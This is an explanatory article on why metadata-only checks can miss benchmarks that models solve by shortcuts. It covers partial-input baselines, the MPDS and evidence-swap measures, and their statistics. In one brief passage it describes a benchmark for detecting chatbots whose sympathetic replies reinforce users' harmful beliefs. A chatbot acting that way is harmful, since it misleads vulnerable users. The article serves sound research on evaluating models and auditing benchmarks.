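# Metadata predictability and evidence dependence: why a metadata-only check can miss benchmarks solved by shortcuts

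## Benchmarks with evidence, and how they can be solved without it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, used to score and compare AI models. Many benchmarks supply a text with each question or claim and ask the model to answer from that text. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking benchmark of this kind. One of its items, labeled "Supported", is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The item includes two Wikipedia passages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other describing that county as the country's most populous.

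A model can score the point by answering "Supported" without combining the two passages. It may have learned about the riots during training, or learned that claims worded like this one are usually true. Averaging over thousands of items removes the effect of lucky guesses, but not of a pattern that runs through those items.

In these benchmarks, the query is the claim, question or hypothesis that the model must judge. The evidence is the accompanying text that the answer should be based on. Metadata are fields that describe the item, such as the question type, answer type or source of the text, and the model may or may not see them. The reader is the model that receives the query and evidence during a test.

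Any score should also be compared with a baseline. The simplest is the majority rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which can differ a lot between splits of the same dataset. FEVER's test set has 3,333 claims for each of its three labels, so the majority rate is one third. In its training set, 80,035 of 145,449 claims are labeled "Supported", so the majority rate is 55 percent (own calculation from the published counts).

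A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies questions about images and video, and groups shortcuts by their source. Some rely on knowledge. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual size of refrigerators. Others rely on statistical patterns in the benchmark itself. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2.

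A model may be able to answer many of a benchmark's questions without the images even when training on the benchmark's text doesn't raise its score. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every question. The training added 17.9 points to the model's score on VSI-Bench but nothing on MMMU, which relies heavily on subject knowledge. Yet GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 52.3 percent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, presumably from what it already knew.

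### Three datasets

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has the simplest format, pairing a premise, which is the evidence, with a hypothesis, which is the query. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how the corpus was built. Paid online workers saw a photo's caption, without the photo, as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For a caption about a soccer game between several males, one worker wrote "Some men are playing a sport" as the entailment. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. The labels are nearly balanced because each caption called for one hypothesis of each kind.

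FEVER contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote and labelled in separate stages. In the first, they wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them, swapping one entity for another or making them more specific. In the second, annotators who did not know the original sentence judged each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. In the full task, a model must find those sentences in Wikipedia, but an experimenter can also supply them with the claim.

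Items labeled "not enough information" have no marked evidence, because the annotators had nothing to mark. To train a model on these items, Thorne and colleagues added either a sentence from the page nearest to the claim or a random sentence from Wikipedia. This text was therefore selected differently from the evidence for other claims, and a model could in principle detect the difference.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions that should take more than one paragraph to answer. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". A paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies the singer Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on an album called "Return to Olympus" connects Wood to the answer, Malfunkshun. Workers also marked the sentences that lead to each answer, called "supporting facts". In one version of the test the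 reader gets the two right paragraphs mixed with eight others, and in another it has to search the openings of all Wikipedia articles. The answer is usually a name, date or phrase from the text, so HotpotQA does not come with a small set of labels as SNLI and FEVER do, and anyone who wants such labels has to add them.

HotpotQA's questions did not always require both paragraphs, though they were designed to. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined the dataset's "bridge" questions, in which an entity links one paragraph to the other, as Wood does above. Only 27 percent of them needed reasoning over both. For another 35 percent, matching the type of entity in the question was mostly enough, because the extra paragraphs were weak distractors. Answering those questions still takes some evidence, but less than the builders intended.

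### Labels from a rule

People judged the items in SNLI and FEVER one by one. That is slow and expensive, and many datasets instead use weak labels, which come from a rule or heuristic. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned this practice into a general system, *Snorkel*. Users write "labelling functions", short programs that each apply a rule of thumb of unknown accuracy, and the software combines their outputs without access to the true labels. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster this way than by labelling by hand.

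Noisy labels may be acceptable in a training set if they allow it to be large. They are a more serious problem in a test set, where the labeling rule determines which answers count as correct.

Question type and answer type are convenient to use in a rule because software can often identify them from the wording. Yang and colleagues assigned HotpotQA's question types with a heuristic that finds the main question word and takes the next word or two. Suppose a team wants to test whether a reader can tell if a question needs one paragraph or two. To avoid judging thousands of items by hand, the team makes a sensible guess and labels every question that compares two things as "two" and every other question as "one".

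The label now depends on the question alone, so replacing both paragraphs with unrelated text would not change it. A reader that has worked out the rule scores 100 percent without opening a paragraph. A careful reader scores lower, even though it has the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?". A reader that notices this answers "one", which is wrong under the rule.

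Not every weak label has this defect. A rule that checks whether the evidence mentions the people in the query is crude, but it does depend on the evidence. Labels written by people can also be tied to metadata. *VQA* (2015) introduced a large set of questions about photographs, with questions and answers written by people, and already included a baseline that gave the most popular answer for each question type. According to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019), answering "yes" to every question that begins with "Do you see a" scores 87 percent on those questions, presumably because people ask mostly about things that are in the picture.

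### Partial-input baselines

The standard way to look for shortcuts is the partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each item. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure as choosing which part to keep, removing everything else from the training and test sets, training a new model from scratch on what remains, and testing it. Retraining matters because a model trained on full items may fail without the evidence simply because the input is unfamiliar, while a new model can learn any clues to the answer in the remaining text.

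Such tests had precursors, including a 2017 result on choosing story endings without reading the story. They became a routine concern for language benchmarks in 2018, when two groups independently tested natural language inference without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs. Given only the hypothesis, it labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label.

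The clues came from the way the workers wrote. The quickest way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so "nobody" and "no" signal a contradiction. So does "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photo. The instructions may have added to the problem. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the finished corpus. Each of these sentences is a fair hypothesis for its caption. The pattern appears only across many items, so inspecting them one at a time won't reveal it, as Feng and colleagues note.

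Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the majority rate on six. On one of them, converted automatically from an older dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the best published system with access to both sentences. Some of that success came from ordinary knowledge, since no context is needed to judge that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, which is legitimate as language understanding but doesn't show that a model used the context.

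Having language models write the items does not solve the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models, including GPT-4, essentially the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86 and 96 percent on the resulting datasets, compared with 72 percent on the human-written original. In the training portion of GPT-4's data, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. The models date from 2023 and nobody filtered their output, so a careful builder could do better today, but the tendency is clearly toward more repetition.

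FEVER has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the language model RoBERTa scored 61.5 percent from the claims alone and 88.9 percent with the evidence. The paper attributes the bias to the artificial way annotators generated the claims.

### Three questions that a score runs together

Partial-input baselines and metadata-only checks address whether anything in the data can predict the labels without the evidence. A separate question is whether a given model uses the evidence, and two models with identical scores can differ on this. A third is whether the benchmark rewards using the evidence, that is, whether a model that uses it can expect a higher score than one that ignores it.

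SNLI shows why it helps to distinguish metadata predictability from evidence dependence. Its labels are highly predictable from the hypothesis. Yet the best model that Gururangan and colleagues retrained with premises scored 86.5 percent, almost 20 points above their hypothesis-only classifier, so reading the premise could probably improve accuracy. It is less clear how much that model relied on the premise, because it scored 93.4 percent on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest.

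*Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) presents a test built from 286 pairs of a gene and a disease. The task is to predict, from a dossier of mostly genetic evidence, whether a drug programme for the pair got past Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. Always guessing the more common outcome would score about 52 percent. A simple classifier that saw only a field marking rare diseases did a little better, at 58.2 percent, and one that saw only the genetic features did not beat the 52 percent baseline. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 78.3 percent with the dossier and 83.6 percent without it. When Brilli and Georgila kept the dossier's numbers but replaced the names with meaningless codes, the model's score fell to 53.1 percent.

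The model probably recognised the pair and recalled the programme's outcome. When asked directly for the recorded outcome, it reported knowing it in some cases, and those answers agreed with its predictions 94 percent of the time. Brilli and Georgila caution that removing a dossier also shortens the prompt and that hiding a name also removes meaning. Even so, the model could pass the test without the evidence, and a check of simple fields would have found little wrong with it.

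*Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) is a four-page paper by Kan Shao, who works at a technology company in Nanjing, for a workshop on hypothesis testing at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It considers benchmarks whose labels come from rules over query types, answer forms or claim patterns. Auditors usually test whether metadata predict those labels. Shao objects that this doesn't show whether the benchmark depends on its evidence, so the paper measures both. The Metadata Prior Dominance Score (MPDS) compares the accuracy of a metadata-only predictor with that of the full system, and ΔEvi is the accuracy the system loses when each item's evidence is replaced with another item's.

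Shao classes the 2018 work as research on dataset artifacts, treats research on the shortcuts of particular models as a separate line of work, and presents the question of what the benchmark rewards as the paper's own. The experiments are small, with four fairly small language models, eight random reshufflings of the evidence, and a central counterexample that Shao constructed. A constructed case is enough to prove that the two measurements can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do so in benchmarks that people actually use. Swapping evidence affects a score only when a model reads it, so ΔEvi always reflects the model as well as the benchmark, which complicates Shao's claim to audit the benchmark itself.

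## How the metadata screen works and what its score means

A metadata screen predicts each item's label from its metadata alone and counts how often the prediction is right. Shao uses a "metadata-majority predictor" for this but doesn't describe its steps. Kohavi described the method exactly in *The Power of Decision Tables* in 1995.

The auditor first chooses a metadata schema, the list of fields to include. Training items with the same value in every field form a group, and the auditor stores the most common label in each group. A new item gets the stored label of its group. If no training item had the same combination of values, it gets the most common label overall.

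The per-question-type baseline in *VQA* is the same method with question type as the only field. For example, it answers "tennis" to every question beginning "What sport", as *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) notes.

Suppose people have judged whether each of 30 questions needs one paragraph or two. An auditor chooses question type and answer type as the fields, builds the table from 20 questions and tests it on the other 10. The numbers below are invented.

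| Question type, answer type | Training labels ("one" / "two") | Stored label | Test labels ("one" / "two") | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparison, yes/no | 1 / 5 | two | 1 / 2 | 2 of 3 |
| comparison, name | 2 / 4 | two | 1 / 1 | 1 of 2 |
| bridge, name | 5 / 2 | one | 3 / 0 | 3 of 3 |
| bridge, date | 1 / 0 | one | 0 / 1 | 0 of 1 |
| comparison, date | 0 / 0 | two (fallback) | 0 / 1 | 1 of 1 |
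| All | 9 / 11 | | 5 / 5 | 7 of 10 |

The table gets seven of the ten test questions right. Always answering "two", the most common training label, would get five right, so in this example the fields carry some information about the label. The table is weakest on bridge questions with a date as the answer. The training set had only one of these, and the next such question had the other label.

### Why the test items must be new

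The table would be right on 15 of the 20 questions used to build it, or 75 percent instead of 70. The difference means little in such a small example, but accuracy is typically higher on training items because each one helped determine its group's stored label. In a group of one, the stored label is that item's own label, so the prediction for it is always right.

*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which a field has a different value for every item and the labels are coin flips. A predictor built from each group's average label then classifies every training item correctly but only half of the new items. Larger groups reduce this overestimate slowly. With two equally likely random labels, a majority table scored on its own training items gets on average 75 percent right with groups of two, 69 percent with groups of five, 62 percent with groups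 of ten and 54 percent with groups of 100, compared with a true accuracy of 50 percent in each case (own calculation).

Adding fields quickly makes the groups small. Five fields with five values each allow 3,125 combinations, more than the number of items in many test sets. A continuous field is worse because hardly any two items have the same value. Kohavi notes that one such field can make the table useless.

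Many benchmarks come with only a test set. The auditor can then use cross-validation, as Brown and colleagues did with their text-only model, by splitting the data into folds and predicting each fold from a table built on the others. Related items should stay in the same fold. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-made features of the questions in VSI-Bench, where several questions can concern the same scene. It scored 43.0 percent when questions were assigned to folds at random, but 38.8 percent when all questions about a scene were in one fold. A baseline based on the most frequent answers scored 34.0 percent, so nearly half of the classifier's apparent lead over the baseline came from splitting related questions across folds (own calculation).

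Very small folds cause an error in the opposite direction. One of Kohavi's datasets has 62 items of each label. Removing any item leaves 61 with its label and 62 with the other, so a majority guess is wrong every time and the estimated accuracy is 0 percent instead of 50. Even with ten folds, majority guessing on a dataset with three equally common labels had an estimated accuracy of 21.5 percent instead of 33.3. Benchmarks with balanced labels, such as SNLI, are the most prone to this error.

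Using a separate training set avoids these problems, but only if its labels follow the same patterns as the test set's. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* rearranged VQA so that the usual answers to each question type differed between training and test. A table built from that training set could do badly even if question type strongly predicted the answers within the test set.

An auditor can also spoil a careful split by trying many schemas and reporting the one that does best on the test items. Kohavi did this deliberately, to see how high the score could go. On a lung-cancer dataset with 32 items and 56 fields, choosing the fields by their test performance gave 100 percent accuracy. Choosing them using only the training items gave 53.3 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for always guessing the majority class.

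### From an accuracy to a ratio

The Metadata Prior Dominance Score divides the accuracy of the metadata predictor by that of the full system, which sees the query and the evidence:

MPDS = Acc_meta / Acc_full

If a full system got nine of the ten test questions above right, the MPDS would be 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. This doesn't mean that 78 percent of the system's right answers came from metadata. The table and the system may be right about different questions, and where both are right, the system may still have read the evidence.

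Shao also gives a chance-corrected form, in which *c* is the majority rate:

MPDS₊ = (Acc_meta − *c*) / (Acc_full − *c*)

In the example, this is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the metadata table achieves half of the system's improvement over always giving one label.

The two forms can give very different results. The first two accuracy pairs in the next table come from Shao, and the rest, including all values of *c*, are constructed for comparison (own calculations).

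| Case | Acc_meta | Acc_full | *c* | MPDS | MPDS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table and system both at chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Fields as good as the full system | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Useless fields, balanced labels | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Useless fields, skewed labels | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| System just above chance | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
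| System just below chance | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.06 | −2.00 |

An MPDS of 1.0 can mean that metadata predicts the labels very well, or that neither the table nor the system has learned anything. Shao acknowledges that the ratio conflates the strength of the metadata with the difficulty of the task.

The ratio also rises when some labels are much more common than others (class skew). If the fields carry no information, the table assigns every example the most common label, and the MPDS is *c* / Acc_full. For a system that is 90 percent accurate, the MPDS of such fields would be 0.37 on FEVER's balanced test set but 0.61 on a set with the label mix of FEVER's training data (own calculation). The correction removes this effect. For instance, Shao's synthetic version of HotpotQA has an MPDS of 0.643 but a corrected score of 0.03.

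The correction becomes unreliable when the full system scores close to the majority rate, because the denominator is then close to zero. On a test of 200 items, the last two rows of the table differ by only four correct answers, but the corrected score changes from 2 to −2.

Brilli and Georgila's gene and disease test shows that this can happen with real data. With the names hidden, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.1 percent, barely above the majority rate of about 52 percent, while the rare-disease field alone gave 58.2 percent. The corrected score is then between about 4 and 10, depending on the exact majority rate behind the rounded 52 percent (own calculation). With the names visible, the model scored 78.3 percent, which gives a corrected score of about 0.24.

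The plain ratio also changes, though less, from 0.74 with names to 1.10 without them, even though the field and the labels are the same. A benchmark's MPDS will therefore fall as models improve, even if the benchmark stays the same. Reporting Acc_meta, Acc_full and *c* separately avoids most of this confusion, and readers can still calculate either ratio from them.

Both ratios can also miss useful metadata, because the majority table stores only the most common label for each group and not its percentage. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of yes/no questions and other questions, and the label is "supported" for 95 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second. Question type helps predict the label, but the table stores "supported" for both groups and so does no better than the majority rate. A measure that uses the percentages would detect this difference. The most common is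 AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen item with a given label gets a higher predicted score for that label than a randomly chosen item without it. AUC is 0.5 for useless fields and 0.77 in this example (own calculation).

What counts as a high score is also unclear. Shao describes 0.643 as moderate and gives 1.0 as an example of a high score, but proposes no cut-off and no way to set one. A single cut-off for the plain ratio would be hard to defend. A cut-off of 0.8, for example, would flag the skewed benchmark in the table above, even though its fields are useless.

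### The fields decide what the screen can find

In CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and that bookcases were the closer object in none of their 42. A metadata screen can detect this pattern if its schema includes the objects' names rather than only the label "depth question".

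*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether automatic judges notice when a chatbot's sympathetic reply reinforces a user's harmful beliefs. Its 3,000 dialogue excerpts come from three source datasets, each of which contributed 500 excerpts labeled "harmful", 300 labeled "productive" and 200 labeled "neutral". A screen that used only the source field would find nothing, because "harmful" is the most common label in all three.

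Han and colleagues also included fields recording how they constructed the excerpts, such as label origin, scenario type, support strategy and template family. With these fields, a metadata-only classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946. The F1 score for a label combines the share of predictions of that label that are correct with the share of items with that label that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A classifier that always answered "harmful" would score 0.22 (own calculation).

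A judge that reads only the dialogue doesn't see these construction fields, so the fields' score doesn't by itself show that a model could exploit them. But a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the dialogues also scored above 0.92, so the construction process had evidently left strong traces in the text.

In response, Han and colleagues built a matched set of 1,500 excerpts. They took 500 user contexts and wrote a new harmful, neutral and productive reply for each. The three kinds of reply had the same average length, 62 tokens (words or pieces of words), and average number of sentences. Each source contributed equal numbers of all three labels, and no context appeared in both the training and test data.

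On this set, the metadata-only classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.4000. One third of the replies are harmful, so always answering "not harmful" also gives exactly 0.4000 (own calculation). This is good evidence that the chosen fields no longer help. The difference from the original score of 0.9946 doesn't measure how much the matching achieved, because the original task was to tell three labels apart and the new one is to tell harmful replies from all others.

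A schema can also include too much. A field that merely records the label under another name will produce a perfect score without revealing any shortcut. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels of the held-out items and checking whether any of their field values change. If a field's values change, it was computed from the label. This check won't catch a field that someone filled in by hand after seeing the label, so the auditor also needs to know how the dataset was made.

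Fields can also come from the text itself. TruthfulQA is a benchmark about common misconceptions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on its original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that offers only two answers, one true and one false. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, recommended it partly because a model can't pick the odd one out of two.

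The two-answer version also has shortcuts. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. These features take too many values for a lookup table, so the researchers used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. In five-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question always in the same fold, the classifier labeled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly without seeing the question, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

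Most of the signal came from negations. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2 percent. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, since the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. The pattern still allows a model to score well above chance by preferring answers that deny something.

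They then removed answer pairs until the six features had an AUC of at most 0.53, down from 0.715 on the full set. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. They chose this threshold to fall roughly where the remaining signal stops being statistically detectable. Weaker signals are detectable in larger benchmarks, so 0.53 is not a general standard either.

As Namjoo and colleagues say, a low score on their audit doesn't certify that a dataset is free of leakage. Chandak and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, fine-tuned a small language model on the answers alone and reached 83 percent on the two-answer version, although some of that may reflect knowledge of the world. The same six features work very well on HaluEval QA, a test of spotting made-up answers, with an AUC of 0.973. The made-up answers there average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and word count is one of the features. On SNLI, the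 features reach an AUC of only 0.591, although Gururangan and colleagues' word-based classifier scored 67.0 percent from the hypotheses alone. The features include the number of words in a hypothesis but not the words themselves, such as "sleeping".

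## How the evidence swap works and what its result means

The metadata screen ignores the evidence, while the evidence swap changes the evidence and nothing else. Shao's procedure has four steps:

1. Score a trained reader on the intact test items. Its accuracy is Acc_full.
2. Shuffle the evidence at random across the items, so that queries come with other items' evidence. Keep every query and label in place.
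3. Score the same reader on the shuffled items, without retraining it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, K times in all, and average the accuracies. The average is Acc_shuf.

The result is the difference between the two accuracies:

ΔEvi = Acc_full − Acc_shuf

If a reader gets 90 percent of the items right with each item's own evidence and an average of 60 percent right with shuffled evidence, ΔEvi is 0.30. The null hypothesis is that the two accuracies are equal, so shuffling the evidence does not change the score. A negative value means that the reader did better with the shuffled evidence.

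The swapped evidence usually no longer fits the label. Suppose the claim about the Rodney King riots is paired with two passages about a footballer. The sensible answer is now "not enough information", but the label is still "Supported", so a reader that uses the passages is marked wrong, while one that answers "Supported" whatever the passages contain is still marked correct.

Shao describes the null hypothesis as invariance of the benchmark's behavior, but equal accuracy is a weaker condition. A reader can change many of its answers after the evidence swap and keep the same accuracy if it gains as many correct answers as it loses. Also counting the changed answers, as the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test does, would reveal these changes.

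### Items that keep their evidence

On average, a random shuffle leaves one item with its own evidence, regardless of how many items there are. This multiplies the expected ΔEvi by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of items (own calculation). The reduction is negligible with 2,000 items but is 10% with ten. To avoid it, the auditor can put the items in random order and give each item the evidence of the next, and the last item the evidence of the first.

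Shared evidence is harder to handle. In SNLI, each caption has three hypotheses, so a hypothesis can get the same caption back from one of the other two. In FEVER, a claim and an altered version of it can rest on the same Wikipedia sentence. These items count as swapped even though the reader still has the relevant evidence, so ΔEvi comes out too low.

The effect is small if there are many different texts. If a benchmark has only 20 passages, each with the same number of questions, about one swap in 20 returns the original passage. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the new text to differ from the old one. Shao calls the SNLI shuffles "premise-level", which may refer to a similar rule, but doesn't explain the term.

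### How precise the result is

Shao used eight shuffles but recommends at least 20. The reported standard deviations across shuffles are small, between about 0.002 and 0.006 for the language models on SNLI and FEVER. On FEVER, the model abstained on 1,980 to 1,994 of the 2,000 items in every shuffle, presumably by answering "not enough information", so it hardly mattered which wrong passage went with which claim.

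The standard deviation across shuffles measures how much the result varies when the auditor reshuffles the same items and gives them to the same trained model. It doesn't include variation from choosing different test items or retraining the model.

Retraining a model can change its ΔEvi a lot. Shao trained SciBERT, a small language model built for scientific text, twice on FEVER with different random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. ΔEvi was 0.6580 in one run and 0.6338 in the other. The gap, 0.0242, is about ten times the shuffle deviation of the first run (0.0025) and six times that of the second (0.0038). If both runs used the same test items, as seems likely, nearly all of the gap comes from training. Two runs are too few to estimate the typical spread, but they show that the reported deviation is not a margin of error for ΔEvi.

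More shuffles would not fix this. In a separate test with 50 shuffles, the deviation was about 0.004. Averaging eight shuffles leaves an error of about 0.0014, and averaging 20 leaves 0.0009 (own calculation). Both errors are much smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of items.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to calculate that uncertainty when two scores come from the same questions. The auditor takes the difference between the scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. For one shuffle with right-or-wrong scoring, this comes to

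SE = √((lost + gained − ΔEvi²) / n)

"Lost" is the share of items that the reader gets right before the swap and wrong after it, and "gained" is the share that go from wrong to right. The next table applies the formula to three invented results, assuming 2,000 independent items (own calculations).

| Case | Lost | Gained | ΔEvi | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | 67% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.0116 | 0.627 to 0.673 |
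| No drop, few answers change | 3% | 3% | 0 | 0.0055 | −0.011 to 0.011 |
| No drop, many answers change | 15% | 15% | 0 | 0.0122 | −0.024 to 0.024 |

The first case resembles the FEVER results, and its standard error is more than four times the shuffle deviation of the first SciBERT run. A drop of 0.65 is far from zero under any reasonable error bar, so the correction hardly affects the conclusion for FEVER. It matters more when comparing two readers or when a result is close to zero.

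If the auditor runs several shuffles, they should average each item's score over the shuffles before computing the standard error. Treating eight shuffles of 2,000 items as 16,000 independent answers would make the standard error much too small.

The items may not be independent either. Miller shows this with DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score. The same adjustment works for differences between scores and is appropriate for SNLI, where hypotheses share captions.

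Pairing the results by item usually improves precision, because much of the variation in difficulty between items cancels out. Brilli and Georgila report a standard error of 0.0133 with pairing and 0.0309 without it for the comparison between the full prompt and the prompt without a dossier. Both figures allow for related items.

None of these formulas covers retraining. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address it in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, a study of models that must say when an event happens in a video. They tested whether further training makes a model depend more on the frames that show the event. To see how large a difference can arise by chance, they trained models using the same recipe but different seeds and compared the results. They counted an effect as real only if it was larger than chance could plausibly produce. An auditor who swaps evidence could do the same with a few extra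 training runs.

### When a result near zero means no effect

A result that doesn't differ significantly from zero may mean that the evidence has no effect on the score, or that the test was too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that with few enough items, no difference is detectable. With 200 items instead of 2,000, the second case in the table would have a 95 percent interval from −0.034 to 0.034, which includes both zero and a drop of three points.

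A statistical test can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen amount, called the equivalence margin, but not that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one to reject differences above the positive margin and one to reject differences below the negative margin. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

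Suppose an auditor decides that a drop of less than 0.02 is too small to matter. In the second case, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.009 to 0.009, so the auditor can conclude that any effect on accuracy is negligible. In the third case, the interval runs from −0.0201 to 0.0201 and the test just fails, although the estimated ΔEvi is zero in both cases (own calculations). Even a successful test would show only that the overall score stays the same. Individual results can still change, as in the third case, where the swap changed whether the answer was right on 30 percent of the items.

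*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margins that the data would pass, but only as bounds on the effects that the data rule out, not as successful tests. The bound in the third case is 0.0201, but whether that is small enough is a separate decision.

That decision depends on the benchmark. In the test set that Shao rebuilt from HotpotQA, 578 of 600 items have the same label. Always giving that label scores 96.3 percent, so using the evidence could add at most 3.7 points (own calculation). A margin of 0.02, or 2 points, looks strict for FEVER but would cover more than half of that possible gain here.

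Shao calls results "near-zero" by inspection, without setting a margin. One such result, for a simple word-based classifier on SNLI, is −0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across shuffles. If shuffling were the only source of error, the average of the eight shuffles would be more than five standard errors below zero (own calculation), which would mean that the right premises made the classifier slightly worse. Calling the result near zero is reasonable, but it implies a margin of at least 0.01, which the paper should have stated.

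### Other ways to change the evidence

Swapping is one of several ways to test whether a reader uses its evidence. The claim about the riots shows how they differ.

| Change | What the reader sees | Answer that now fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | The two original passages | Supported |
| Deletion | No passages | Not enough information |
| Swap | Passages from any other item | Usually "not enough information" |
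| Swap within a metadata group | Passages from a similar item, such as another claim about a US event | Usually "not enough information" |
| Edit | The original passages, altered to make the county only the second most populous | Refuted |

The simplest way to change the evidence is to delete it. This fits a definition in *REALHOP* (2026), which counts a piece of evidence as behaviorally necessary for a model if the model answers correctly with it and incorrectly without it. Necessity in this sense depends on the model, because a model may answer correctly from memory even when nothing else supplied with the question leads to the answer.

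Unlike deletion, a swap keeps the prompt's format and, on average, its length. But it also introduces misleading evidence. A reader that has memorized where the riots took place may answer "Supported" when it gets no passages and "not enough information" when it gets passages about a footballer. The swap then shows a drop for this item and deletion doesn't. Both results are correct, because the reader can answer without the evidence, but its answer changes when the evidence is swapped.

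Brilli and Georgila tried both changes on their gene and disease test, where Claude Opus 5 had been more accurate without a dossier than with one. Dossiers that came from other items or had scrambled numbers also gave lower accuracy than no dossier. This suggests that the mere presence of a dossier was part of the problem. Brilli and Georgila don't draw a firm conclusion, because even the correct dossiers contained little information about the outcome, so a swap could remove little. They recommend using swaps where the original evidence is known to be informative.

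They also ran a positive control, a check that the test can detect an effect when there is one. The model scored 96.2 percent when a line added to the prompt agreed with the right answer 95 percent of the time, and 47.9 percent when the line had no relation to the answer. This shows that the model could follow evidence that stated a verdict outright. It doesn't show that the test would detect the use of clues scattered through a dossier, which is harder.

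Editing the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct is a stricter test than swapping it. A careful model and a confused one can both answer incorrectly after a swap, but apart from lucky guesses, only a model that follows the edited evidence gives the new answer. For text, this is slow to do for thousands of items because someone has to write each edit and check that it changes the label.

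For video, the edit can be automated. Jin and colleagues swapped the frames showing an event with an equally long block from elsewhere in the same video, then checked whether the model's answer moved to the event's new position. They tested three publicly available models that had been trained to be more accurate on this task. Those models' answers moved with the event 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the answers of the base model they were trained from.

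Yet those models did not depend on the event's frames more than the original model did. To measure this, Jin and colleagues blacked out the event and recorded how much less likely the model then judged the correct answer to be. As a placebo, they also blacked out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video, and they subtracted that effect from the first. For all three models, the change in this difference from the original model was within the range they attributed to chance. A model can therefore become better at finding an event from its frames without becoming less able to answer when they are missing.

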